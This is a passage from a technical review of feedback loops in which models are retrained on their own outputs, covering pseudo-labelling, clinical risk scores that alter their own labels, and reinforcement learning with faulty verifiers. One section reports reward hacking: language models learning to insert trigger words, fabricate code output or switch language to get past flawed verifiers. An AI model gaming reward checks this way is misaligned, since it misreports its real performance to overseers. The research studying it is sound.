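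Their experiments tested the bound on three tasks. The first used CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10, rebalanced so that half were dogs. The initial classifier learned from 50,000 images, and each of 90 rounds added 5,000 more. The share of images classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the dataset grew tenfold.

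This classifier is stable even though it gives the most likely class. Taori and Hashimoto explain this by distributional generalization, in which networks that fit their training labels perfectly also reproduce the label proportions within groups of similar inputs. If 30% of the labels in such a group are wrong, the network errs on roughly 30% of new inputs from it. In the region example, an error rate of 100% would fall to 55%, then 33%, then 21% with repeated retraining. A network that memorises its labels could thus correct an error that a smoother one would keep. Robust losses and early stopping, which help against random noise by suppressing minority labels, may therefore make copied errors last longer.

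The second task was to label the activities and people in photographs from a dataset called imSitu. In activities where about 70% of the human labels were "female", the initial model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. Most of the amplification happened in the initial training, before any feedback. The bound is useless here because the initial δ is about 20 points, so even 2δ would take the share past 100%. In activities with mostly male labels, "female" predictions fell below 10%.

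For the third task, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences. They compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word from the most probable candidates, with beam search, which looks for the most likely whole continuation. The model wrote 80% of each round's new text. They counted quotation marks as a measure of repetitive output. Over 13 rounds, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the bound, which used an estimate of δ from the initial model alone. Later models may have been less well calibrated.

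Toxicity followed a different pattern. It stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, although 23% of the original human text was toxic. The loop amplified the model's tendency to write less toxic text than people did.

They then tested the sampling explanation by deliberately overfitting GPT-2 with five times as many passes through the training data. With beam search, the final number of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. This drop supports the explanation, but few developers would accept the overfitted model, because it was much worse at predicting new text and 25% of the five-word sequences in its output came straight from the training data, compared with 11% before.

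### When a model's own labels improve it

Retraining can help even when it uses only the model's own answers (a = 1), as Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*. Their theorem covers two classes that a straight boundary can separate with a margin. Each original label is wrong with the same probability p < 1/2, independently of the others. The first classifier averages the feature vectors of the training examples, after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. It then relabels all the examples, and a second classifier repeats the averaging with the new labels.

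In an illustration with 300 examples, 50 dimensions and 40% wrong labels, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When the classes were closer together, retraining left accuracy at 68%.

The original errors largely cancel in the first average, and the remaining noise only tilts the first classifier's boundary, so the classifier errs mostly near that boundary. If the classes are well separated, few examples lie there, and correct labels on the examples farther away dominate the second average. The tilt then shrinks, even though the labels used for retraining include all of the first classifier's mistakes. If the classes are poorly separated, too many examples lie near the boundary for this to work.

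The proof compares a lower bound on the first classifier's error with an upper bound on the second's. The main exponent contains (1 − 2p)² in the lower bound and approximately 1 − 2p in the upper bound. At p = 0.4 these are 0.04 and 0.2, which is why the second classifier's advantage grows as the labels get noisier. The guarantee applies when p is close to one half and the number of examples lies between d/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)², ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of dimensions.

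The randomness of the noise matters because it leaves the first classifier approximately right. If the original labels mark every female doctor as a nurse, the first model will learn that rule and mislabel the whole group instead of just a thin band of examples near the decision boundary. Das and colleagues leave non-uniform noise to future work, although they report gains in an experiment with human annotation errors.

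The paper's main experiments also used random noise, added to keep individual labels private. In the noisiest CIFAR-10 test, only 33% of the given labels were right, compared with 59% of the first model's predictions on the same images. Retraining on all the predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. The prediction matched the given label on 31% of the examples, and 76% of those labels were right. Retraining on only those examples raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 63.8%.

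The strict disagreement filter, the second procedure, can remove all the evidence against the model's mistakes. Average accuracy still improves, because labels that are 76% correct are so much better than labels that are 33% correct. Average accuracy can therefore rise while some errors become more entrenched.

More accurate labels can't fully explain why retraining helps. In the least noisy test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, full retraining raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%, even though the model's predictions were slightly less accurate than the given labels (66.5% compared with 68.1%). Perhaps the model's errors did less damage to the rest of what the network learned because they were more regular than random flips.

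### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling

Semi-supervised learning starts with a small set of human labels and uses the model's predictions, called pseudo-labels, to label the rest of the data. Researchers call its characteristic failure confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines this as overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels, which makes the network more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct later. In malware detection, *ADAPT* (2025) calls the same problem self-poisoning.

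With 4,000 human labels, a simple version of pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4% on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on CIFAR-100. Arazo and colleagues reduced these rates to 7.2% and 41.8% with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat gets a label in the same proportions, so training is less likely to make the network certain of any single pseudo-label. In the region model, mixup weakens the amplification.

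With only 500 human labels, the CIFAR-10 error was still 32.1%. A training batch of 100 images then contains about one human label, far below the 56% needed to outweigh the pseudo-labels in a region the model gets wrong. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of human-labelled images per batch. Repeating the same 500 labels gives them more weight but adds no information about regions they don't cover.

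Retraining reinforces whichever label the model currently scores highest, so early mistakes should matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias was worse with fewer human labels, and that better pseudo-labels helped more at the start of training than later. The usual defence is a confidence threshold, which can be fixed, differ by class or adapt during training (*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2026).

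Training a language model on its own majority votes can amplify both right and wrong answers. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that the exponential gain from voting carries over to sampled answers if the right answer is the model's most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more samples make it more likely to win the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an answer is then rewarded, becomes more frequent and wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper also finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

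Average accuracy nevertheless rose in the experiments. Training on majority votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics, from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest of five levels of MATH-500 and from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest. Some of this gain probably came from better-formatted or shorter answers, because the starting scores on easy and hard problems were much closer together than they would normally be for a model that can do mathematics.

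## Simulated retraining of deployed classifiers on labels they have altered

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses hospital records to simulate what happens when a classifier's mistakes become training labels. The classifier predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctors trust it, they may stop treating the patient and give only palliative care, which relieves symptoms. The patient then dies, the record matches the prediction, and the next model learns the same mistake. As with the lender, only false alarms lead to labels that match the wrong prediction, because a patient wrongly expected to survive dies despite treatment and the record shows the error.

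### The label rule

In 2022, Adam and colleagues extended this work to neural networks and more remedies. Both papers use the same rule for the recorded label ỹ, where 1 means death and y is the outcome under ordinary treatment:

- ỹ = 1 if y = 1
- ỹ = 1 with probability p if y = 0 and the model predicts death
- ỹ = 0 otherwise

The probability p corresponds to the adoption probability a, but it applies only to false alarms, and nobody makes independent errors. Most runs in the 2022 paper set p = 1, so every patient the model wrongly flags dies. This setting represents a system whose decisions no doctor checks.

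The number of wrong labels depends on the false positive rate, the share of true survivors whom the model flags. About 10% of the patients in the hospital data died. Out of 1,000 patients, a model with a false positive rate of 20% causes 180 of the 900 survivors to be recorded as deaths. Together with the 100 genuine deaths, that makes 280 recorded deaths, of which 64% are wrong. At a false positive rate of 5%, 31% are wrong.

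### Data and models

The hospital data come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records from Boston that spans two decades. The 2022 experiments used 31,000 samples with 48 features each to predict death within 48 hours. The researchers trained the first model on data from 1996 to 1998. For each later year, they altered the new labels according to the rule, retrained the model from scratch and tested it on the following year's patients.

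The researchers also used two standard benchmarks as a check outside medicine. In one, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (49,000 people), and in the other, whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk (1,000 people). Neither dataset has dates, so they split the data at random and usually kept 40% for updates.

The simulations covered five networks. The simplest was logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and the others had one to four. The one-layer network had 10 hidden units, and the four-layer network had layers of 800, 400, 200 and 100 units, or about 460,000 parameters. Each ran with ten random seeds.

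The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who dies a higher risk score than a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 2020 paper, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that never changed after 1997 had a much lower AUC than one retrained every year on true labels, but a higher AUC than one retrained every year on altered labels. So a hospital that can't obtain clean labels loses accuracy whether or not it retrains.

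### Why recorded performance can look good

Suppose the model with the 20% false positive rate also catches 80 of the 100 patients who would die anyway. With p = 1, all 260 patients it flags die, and so do the 20 it misses. The hospital's records then give a far better picture of the model than the true outcomes do:

| Measure | On true outcomes | On recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of deaths the model predicted) | 80% | 93% |
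| Precision (share of predicted deaths that were correct) | 31% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 98% |

A "silent trial", in which a hospital runs the model without showing anyone its predictions, can't reveal this problem because the predictions don't change any outcomes.

The inflated sensitivity can serve as a warning, so Adam and colleagues proposed testing whether sensitivity on recorded labels rises after deployment. With 1,000 training records and an initial false positive rate of 5%, the test needed 440 new records, and the actual false positive rate had hardly changed by then. With 100 training records, the test needed 40 new ones, but the false positive rate had already reached 25%. A change in the patient population could also raise sensitivity, so a positive result would need investigation before anyone blames the model.

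A model can get worse without its AUC falling, even when AUC is measured on true labels. In one 2020 experiment with logistic regression, AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false positive rate kept rising. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, but the false positive rate also depends on the cut-off, the risk score above which the model predicts death. The researchers reset the cut-off after every update to give a 20% false positive rate on the data they had.

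The cut-off can drift even if the ranking never changes. At first, the model flags the highest-scoring 20% of survivors, and the hospital records them as deaths, leaving 80% of true survivors recorded as survivors. The first update sets a new cut-off that flags 20% of those, or another 16% of all true survivors, so the true false positive rate rises to 36%. The second update raises it to 49%, and the fourth to 67%. These figures assume that the cut-off depends only on the newest labels. In the experiment, it also depended on the original clean records, which slowed the drift.

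### What makes the damage worse

Developers often choose the cut-off that gives the best F1 score on validation data. In the 2022 experiments, this produced false positive rates of 19% on the hospital data, 12% on the income data and 36% on the credit data. On the hospital data, Adam and colleagues also tried a cut-off with a 9% false positive rate. This gave a lower F1 score at first, but AUC after 2002 was higher on average, and the four-layer network eventually had a better F1 score too. They recommend simulating several updates before deployment and choosing the cut-off with the best average score across them.

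The location of wrong labels matters as well as their number. A model with a 20% false positive rate and p = 0.5 produces about as many wrong labels in the first update as one with a 10% rate and p = 1, but it held up considerably better. Adam and colleagues point out that p = 0.5 corrects a random half of the false alarms, whereas a stricter cut-off removes only those near the old cut-off. The correct labels on the remaining false alarms probably also help when p = 0.5, because they give the next model some evidence against those mistakes, while the new data contain none when p = 1.

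The 2020 paper varied p, the share of cases in which clinicians follow the model instead of their own judgement. False positives rose more slowly when p was between 0.5 and 0.9 than under blind trust. The clinicians' own false positive rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%, made little difference. In another version, trust fell as the model's false positive rate on the original training data rose. This helped with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not with a random forest. The random forest's cut-off rose with each update, so it produced fewer false positives on the original data and the simulated clinicians trusted it more.

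At an initial false positive rate of 20%, larger networks deteriorated faster, and logistic regression started out best and declined much less than the deeper networks. At 10%, network size had no clear effect. With true labels, the four-layer network overtook logistic regression once it had enough data, so a developer who compared the two on true labels could choose the one that declines more when labels are altered.

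This seems to conflict with Taori and Hashimoto's finding that networks which memorise their labels can limit feedback, but memorising helps only if some of the labels on the model's mistakes are right. When p = 1, all the new labels on false alarms are wrong, and a flexible network can fit them more closely than a simple one.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, substantially reduced the deterioration in the four-layer network. Dropout worked slightly better. Both also improved the initial model, before it had altered any labels, so part of their benefit is ordinary protection against overfitting.

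### Frequent updates and discarded data

Frequent retraining did extra harm only when old data was also discarded. On the income data, Adam and colleagues started with 5,000 clean examples and retrained a one-layer network after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new ones. When they kept all the data, the final AUC did not differ significantly between the three schedules. With a sliding window, which drops the oldest examples as new ones arrive, the most frequent updates gave the worst results. The same pattern appeared on the hospital data, and it disappeared when the model did not alter any labels.

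The window holds 5,000 examples, so the original clean ones are gone once 5,000 new ones have arrived, however often the model is retrained. From then on, every label in the window was collected while a model was in use. Over the whole experiment, errors can compound roughly 60 times if the model is retrained after every 500 examples, but only 12 times if it is retrained after every 2,500.

Discarding old data can be sensible for one problem and harmful for another. Earlier research on the Boston data had recommended refitting on only the past year, because this adapted fastest when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. In the 2020 simulations, it was the second-worst way to update, ahead of only a single training step on the newest batch.

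A model can also recover without any remedy. Adam and colleagues trained a model on 100 artificial examples with ten features, then added 1,000 more over 100 updates. Altered labels lowered the AUC at first, but it later recovered. They attribute the recovery to the correct labels that accumulated alongside the wrong ones, since such a simple task needs few examples. They saw no comparable recovery on the more complex hospital data.

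### Finding the wrong labels

The 2022 paper also compares random errors directly with errors caused by the model. In both cases, some negative examples had positive labels. For the noise that the paper calls uniform, the researchers chose these examples at random from all the negatives, which makes it class-conditional noise. For the model-caused noise, they were the model's own false positives. Three methods then tried to pick them out of 200 new examples:

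- The low-confidence method flags examples that the model classified as positive with scores close to the cut-off.
- Leave-one-out trains the model with and without each example, and flags it if the validation loss is lower without it.
- Data Shapley repeats that comparison over many different subsets of the training data.

On the income data, all three methods found random errors more often than chance. They had more trouble with errors caused by the model, and the low-confidence method did best. On the credit data, only the low-confidence method beat chance for random errors, and none beat chance for errors caused by the model.

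The credit task was harder overall (test AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.90 for income), and its test set was small. Two methods failed there even on random errors, so the source of the noise can't explain all of the failure. The income data give clearer evidence, because all three methods worked on random errors and had more difficulty only when the errors followed the model. The low-confidence method probably kept some of its advantage because a well-calibrated model makes more of its false alarms near the cut-off, but the method still misses confident false alarms.

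### Remedies, from most to least successful

Dropping every new example that the model had classified as positive, whatever its recorded label, worked best on the hospital data with a four-layer network and a false positive rate of 20%. In the 2020 experiments, this method also came closest to an ideal filter that removed all the wrong labels and no others. Unlike a filter that removes labels the model disagrees with, it keeps the deaths the model missed and removes the new examples that would confirm its predictions of death.

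This remedy prevents the next model from learning anything new about the patients the previous model rated most at risk. The remedy's success may also be partly specific to MIMIC-IV, where dropping these patients improved AUC even without feedback.

In 2020, dropping some of the recorded positives at random was nearly as good. With a false positive rate of 20%, most recorded deaths are wrong, so deleting one at random is more likely to remove an error than a correct label. But this can't be the full explanation, because the methods ranked in the same order at a rate of 5%, where most recorded deaths are correct.

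The second-best remedy in 2022 was learning to reweight examples (LRE), which gives a training example more weight if learning from it reduces the loss on a clean validation set. LRE required the most computation of any method, as well as clean labels for the validation set. Without feedback, it did worse than ordinary training because it slowed learning from new data.

Hausman rescaling came third. It is a class-conditional correction from econometrics with the same form as forward correction. With a false positive rate of 20% and no deaths recorded as survivals, training compares the recorded labels with 0.2 + 0.8u, where u is the model's predicted probability of death.

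The correction assumes every survivor has a 20% chance of a false death label. In the simulation, the chance is 100% for survivors the model flags and zero for the rest, so the assumption is wrong for every survivor. The correction still slowed the decline, though less on the income data than on the hospital data.

A class-conditional correction can also help somewhat here, probably because the model's errors all go in one direction, as they did in the example of the missed diagnoses. With a cut-off of one half, 60% of the labels must be wrong to change the model's answer with the correction, compared with 50% without it. That helps while the original clean records remain in the training data, but it can't fix a model trained only on labels it has altered. Adam and colleagues recommend the correction mainly because it adds almost no overhead and works alongside other remedies.

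Dropping only low-confidence positives also helped somewhat in 2022, though in 2020 it had done worse than dropping positives at random. The method assumes calibrated scores and a stable patient population, and Adam and colleagues suspected that their data violated these assumptions.

All these results are probably close to a worst case. The labels came from a simulation in which every false alarm caused a death, and several methods were given the model's false positive rate. The networks were also small by current standards, so the finding that larger ones deteriorate faster may not extend to models with billions of parameters.

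### When correct predictions change the outcome

Correct warnings can also corrupt the labels when they lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Adam and colleagues exclude this case from error amplification, but Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse it in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Suppose a risk score shows that a drug leads to emergency admissions. Doctors take patients off the drug, admissions fall, and a new score trained on the earlier prescriptions and later admissions underestimates the drug's danger.

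Write ρₜ for the risk that the score gives a certain kind of patient in round t. If each new score fits the latest data perfectly, then

ρₜ₊₁ = h(ρₜ)

where h(ρ) is the share of these patients who fall ill when doctors act on a score of ρ. A higher score leads to more intervention and less illness, so h slopes downwards. Successive scores therefore land alternately above and below a single balance point, whereas a self-confirming error stays on the same side.

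The outcome depends on how strongly doctors respond to the score. If patients have an untreated risk of 60% and doctors reduce it by a percentage equal to half the score, a score of 60% leads to a 30% reduction, which brings the risk down to 42%. With repeated retraining, the score goes from 60% to 42%, then 47%, and settles at about 46%. That final score is accurate while doctors act on it, but it understates the patients' risk without treatment.

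If doctors instead treat only patients with scores above 50%, and treatment lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, the scores never settle. The first score is 60%, so everyone gets treatment and 20% fall ill. After retraining on those outcomes, the score is 20%, so nobody gets treatment and 60% fall ill again. Liley and colleagues prove that smooth responses also lead to a lasting oscillation if they are steep enough at the balance point.

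Retraining on labels the model has altered is a practical concern. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a Scottish risk score, whose developers had to consider that family doctors could already see the third version and act on it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a cardiac risk score. A new version fitted to ordinary patient data would estimate the risk that remains after doctors have seen the old score and possibly acted on it. Retraining on the outcomes doesn't cause this problem if a score only informs patients and changes no treatment.

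### Later evidence from hospitals

A larger simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 critical-care admissions from two health systems. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged), according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that no updating method preserved performance in every case.

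One model can also contaminate another's labels. Vaid and colleagues trained a new mortality model after a model for acute kidney injury had been in use, and the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that records only the predictions of the model it plans to retrain would miss this source of error.

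A model looks worse than it is when its alerts prompt interventions that prevent the outcomes it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the probability of intervention rose by 16 percentage points, the records understated sensitivity by about 40% and precision by about 65%, although the model had not changed. They recovered the true figures using an estimate of how much the treatment reduces risk. Outside a simulation, that estimate requires the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both treatment and outcome.

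*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) gives more realistic figures for a hospital with a model in use. It studies CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The researchers then used these results in further simulations of retraining. In the setting closest to the hospital's own data, which assumed that 10% of alerts prevent a bad outcome, AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes added up over time.

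Colacci and colleagues also found that it may help to remove patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, since treatment may have prevented one. In the intensive-care example, the suspect records are instead those in which a bad outcome followed the alert. A hospital that can't tell which effect dominates would have to drop both groups, which together include every flagged patient.

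## Reinforcement learning when reward errors follow the model's answers

A language model trained by RLVR learns only from answers it produces, so a wrong reward does the most harm when it is given to a mistake the model makes often.

### One problem with three answers

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.2, a favoured wrong answer with probability 0.6 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. The model has a score for each answer, and a higher score means a higher probability. On average, a policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to

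pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i, rᵢ is its average reward and r̄ is the mean reward over everything the model outputs. The changes depend on where the rewards come from:

| Source of the reward | Right answer | Favoured wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Perfect verifier with 20% random flips | +0.096 | −0.072 | −0.024 |
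| Key that names the favoured wrong answer | −0.12 | +0.24 | −0.12 |
| Key that names the other wrong answer | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.16 |

Random flips multiply every change by 0.6, the value of J at that noise rate, so the right answer still gains. If the key marks the favoured wrong answer as correct, that answer gains instead, 1.5 times as fast as the right answer would with a perfect verifier. If the key marks the rarer wrong answer as correct, the right answer loses only a third as much as it does when the key marks the favoured one.

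Suppose the model has the same habit on many similar problems, and some of the answer keys give the wrong answer it favours while the rest are correct. Training widens the wrong answer's lead over the right one once more than 44% of the keys are wrong. The similarity to the adoption threshold of 0.44 is a coincidence. Between 44% and 50%, the right answer still receives more reward on average, so a long enough run would favour it, but a short run could make the wrong answer more common than before.

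### Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers, initially to check a result from Shao and colleagues. Shao and colleagues had trained the same model on supposedly incorrect answer keys and reported MATH-500 accuracy within 5% of that from training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly incorrect keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format.

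To remove the correct keys, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker compared these answers with the supposedly wrong key, and GPT-5 judged the keys that the checker hadn't matched. Zhu and Kang also read samples of 100 and revised the judge's instructions until a new sample contained no errors. This process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

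Training on these keys instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and, on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC, by 10.0 and 8.5 points. It did no better than rewarding every answer in the required format, right or wrong. Across the benchmarks, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

Yet the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. This matches the three-answer example, since the model already gave many of the answers in the key. A developer who watched only the training reward would have preferred the wrong keys. The model's outputs also became less varied, with 9% lower entropy on average. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

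The model trained on wrong keys still did slightly better than the untrained model on a single attempt, but up to 6.1% worse with several attempts per problem. It had become more consistent, perhaps partly by learning the answer format, but could solve fewer problems overall.

Random keys did even more damage. When the key was a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, although Zhu and Kang stopped these runs early because pilot runs had collapsed. The study therefore shows that errors drawn from the model are harmful, but it does not show that they are worse than all random errors.

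The three-answer example doesn't explain this result, because most random keys should match none of the model's answers and so have no effect. One possible explanation is GRPO's normalisation. If one of 16 attempts happens to match a random key, its normalised score is 3.9 however poor its reasoning, so rare accidental matches can produce large updates. With random keys, unlike random flips, right answers practically always fail, so J can't be positive.

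Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and tested five modified algorithms, including the forward correction from Cai and colleagues with the true noise rates. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. Forward correction still gives a pass a higher reward than a fail, even on problems with a wrong key, where the model's mistake passes. The noise rate is only the share of keys that are wrong, so it can't be used to identify those problems.

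Ordinary human errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones, and forward correction did not reliably help. These errors are specific to particular questions, but Zhu and Kang didn't measure how often they matched the models' own mistakes.

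### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A wrong key affects one problem directly, but a flaw in the verifier can reward the same behaviour on every problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tests such flaws on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The researchers added deliberate errors to a perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%. After training, their accuracy was:

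| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything that contained "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
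| Accepted anything that contained "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. The clearest exception is OLMo with random false negatives, which finished 13.5 points below its clean result, perhaps because 500 steps were too few.

Systematic false negatives also delayed improvement until the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen began answering in Chinese, OLMo found a way around the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't avoid these errors this way if the verifier rejects all answers to a whole class of problems.

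Systematic false positives reward a model for producing more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stalled, which the paper calls a plateau. In a collapse, the true reward falls during training, sometimes to almost nothing.

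The two trigger words led to different outcomes because the models learned the behaviour that usually accompanies each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", they wrote something that looked like computer code and made up its output.

The researchers measure this difference with conditional advantage. They sample answers from the untrained model, compute each answer's advantage A* using the perfect verifier, and average it over the set Sₜ of answers that contain a trigger t:

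C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ

A positive value means that answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same problems. To test whether this predicts the outcome, the researchers took three-word phrases that OLMo used in 5% to 15% of its answers and trained a separate model for each, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four examples show the pattern:

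| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one led to collapse and the other to a plateau. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and rare ones tended to disappear. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually spread and caused a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

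A rare phrase probably disappears because it helps only while answers without it often fail. If the model learns to solve the sums before the phrase spreads, using the phrase brings almost no extra reward. This would also explain why, in another test, training was much slower but did not fully collapse when "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, and was close to normal at 50%. A trigger that works half the time stops being useful once ordinary solutions succeed more often than that, but ordinary solutions can never do better than a trigger that always works.

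The initial error rate doesn't reflect any of this because it is measured on the untrained model's answers, and training changes those answers. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas the full range had the right answer in the middle.

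The same flaw can also affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word had no effect on it. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, the model collapsed at most tolerance levels, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. A verifier's false positive rate therefore depends on the model being trained and its stage of training.

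Occasional use of a perfect verifier helped with plateaus more than with collapse. Using one on every tenth step mostly turned the plateaus into delays. The "python" run still collapsed, though slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, which produced no update, so the models learned only on the steps with the perfect verifier.

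The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they come from one arithmetic task with artificial errors. Real verifiers may have several flaws that interact.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from 58 studies that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. They report that when one language model was trained with another as its judge, 94% of its outputs converged on a generic phrase that the judge accepted. By contrast, in another experiment, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and the false positives didn't multiply over 800 steps.

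Gupta and Joshi class Zhu and Kang's wrong keys as errors that a model cannot exploit. But the model earned far more reward from those keys, even though they offer no trick that works on every problem, so a sharp line between exploitable and unexploitable errors may not fit this case. The survey's evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

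### Majority votes as rewards

Majority-vote training treats the model's most common answer as correct. In the three-answer example, the favoured wrong answer would win almost every vote, so almost every training step would reinforce the mistake.

The method can still produce large gains in short runs. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on benchmark questions without using the correct answers. Each vote used 64 attempts. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of difficult science questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from an average of 26.8% to 35.0% over the four benchmarks.

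Wrong majority answers can do little harm at first. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers in the TTRL study were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When a wrong answer wins the vote, only attempts that match it or give the right answer receive a wrong reward, because other wrong answers correctly receive no reward. These percentages imply that when the majority answer was wrong, only about 13% of attempts received a wrong reward.

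That protection disappears as the model's answers converge. Once every vote is unanimous, a wrong winner makes every reward for that problem wrong. If the winners never changed, reward accuracy (the share of rewards that are correct) would fall from 92% to 37% while the training reward rose to its maximum.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how much an update can strengthen the majority answer. Let p be its current probability and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward before taking another vote, the new probability p′ would satisfy

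p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

With β = 1, a favoured wrong answer would rise from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Actual training takes smaller steps, but if the same answer always wins and each step makes it more probable, its probability still approaches 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, whether the most likely answer is right or wrong.

This proof relies heavily on the assumption that each problem's winning answer stays fixed. Training on one problem can change the model's answers to another, and in one of Zuo and colleagues' runs the accuracy of the majority vote rose during training. Their models could also become more accurate than the initial majority vote, which wouldn't happen if every winner stayed the same.

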